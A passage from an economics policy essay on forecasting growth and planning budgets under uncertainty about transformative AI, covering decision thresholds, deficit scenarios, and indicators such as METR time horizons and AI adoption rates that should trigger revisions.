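probability that the break is real > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed break)

If a false alarm does twice as much harm as a missed break, the probability of a break has to exceed 67% to justify acting on it. The San Francisco Fed's regime-switching estimates for the end of 2025 were 57% using labour productivity and 21% using total factor productivity (TFP), so neither would have been enough. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the decision depends on which estimate the policymaker trusts.

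Central banks can wait for evidence of explosive growth because it would show up within a few quarters and they can change interest rates at any meeting. Budgets are harder to reverse than interest rate decisions.

Suppose a government plans on growth of 2.6%, the equivalent rate from the example with a 5% chance of a boom. There is an 80% chance that growth will be 1.8%, which would leave GDP after ten years about 7% smaller than planned. CBO's rule of thumb is that 0.1 points of productivity growth changes deficits by $300 billion over ten years, so deficits would be about $2.3 trillion larger than planned. If the government instead plans on 1.8% and growth turns out to be 3%, deficits would be about $3.6 trillion smaller than planned. That mistake is easier to undo, but people may have paid higher taxes or gone without public services for a decade.

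A sensible response is to base permanent commitments on the 1.8% and write laws that release extra spending only after extra revenue arrives.

A government that misses a break could still be in trouble, because fast growth may come with fewer jobs and less revenue from taxes on wages. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that if AI progress is rapid, the share of adults in the labour force will fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for roughly 10 million of the missing workers. Some preparations, such as working out how to tax profits if wages shrink, are worth making even when the probability of a boom is quite low, because little is wasted if it never comes.

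### Evidence that should change the forecast

Forecasters can decide in advance what evidence would make them revise. This guards against revising too slowly, as they have in the past, and against explaining away each new figure. The triggers in the table are examples, and each institution would have to choose its own.

| Indicator | Recent reading | Possible trigger | What to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
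| AI capability | METR time horizon of up to 27 hours | Models reliably complete month-long tasks, including untidy ones | Probability of transformative AI |
| AI investment | More than half of 2026 growth in business investment | Growth in spending stops, or housing recovers while AI spending keeps rising | Two-year growth forecast and neutral rate |
| Adoption by firms | About 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026 | More than 5% of work before 2030 | Ten-year allowance for AI |
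| Productivity by industry | No clear link to AI exposure | Heavy users of AI pull ahead for two years, and adjusted TFP growth rises | Baseline productivity trend |

Measures of AI capability give the earliest warning. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025 and has recently been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach a month of work, or about 170 hours, around September 2027. But METR mainly tests software tasks, and a company can't leave important work to a system that fails half the time. Better scores should therefore raise the probability of transformative AI without directly raising the growth forecast.

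Bayes' rule shows how much new results should change a forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster starts with the economists' 14% for rapid progress, and the new results are three times as likely under rapid progress as otherwise, the probability rises to 33%. If rapid progress has a 10% chance of bringing explosive growth, the probability of explosive growth rises only from 1.4% to 3.3%. Even that increase is enough to matter for a thirty-year projection of average output.

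Investment figures arrive quickly but reflect companies' hopes, so sales are a better measure of what they have achieved. Warsh cited reports that the two leading AI companies were selling access to their models at an annual rate of more than $100 billion, up more than 500% from a year earlier. If investment keeps growing while sales level off, forecasters should give more weight to a scenario in which AI disappoints.

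Adoption is harder to measure, because a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI for one task or many. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists described current use as "wide but shallow". The share of work that uses AI is a better measure than the share of firms that use it. Acemoglu's inputs imply that 4.6% of work will use AI after ten years. If the share passes 5% before 2030, forecasters who rely on his low estimate should raise that estimate.

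Productivity by industry is the most direct evidence, but the data arrive late and are often revised. Faster growth in software or finance would be more convincing if it appeared in the firms that use AI most and did not only reflect job cuts after a hiring boom. Forecasters who wait for this evidence before changing anything will be late again. They can instead raise the probability of a boom when AI capability improves, raise the ten-year allowance when companies hand over more work to AI, and leave the baseline trend unchanged until productivity has picked up.
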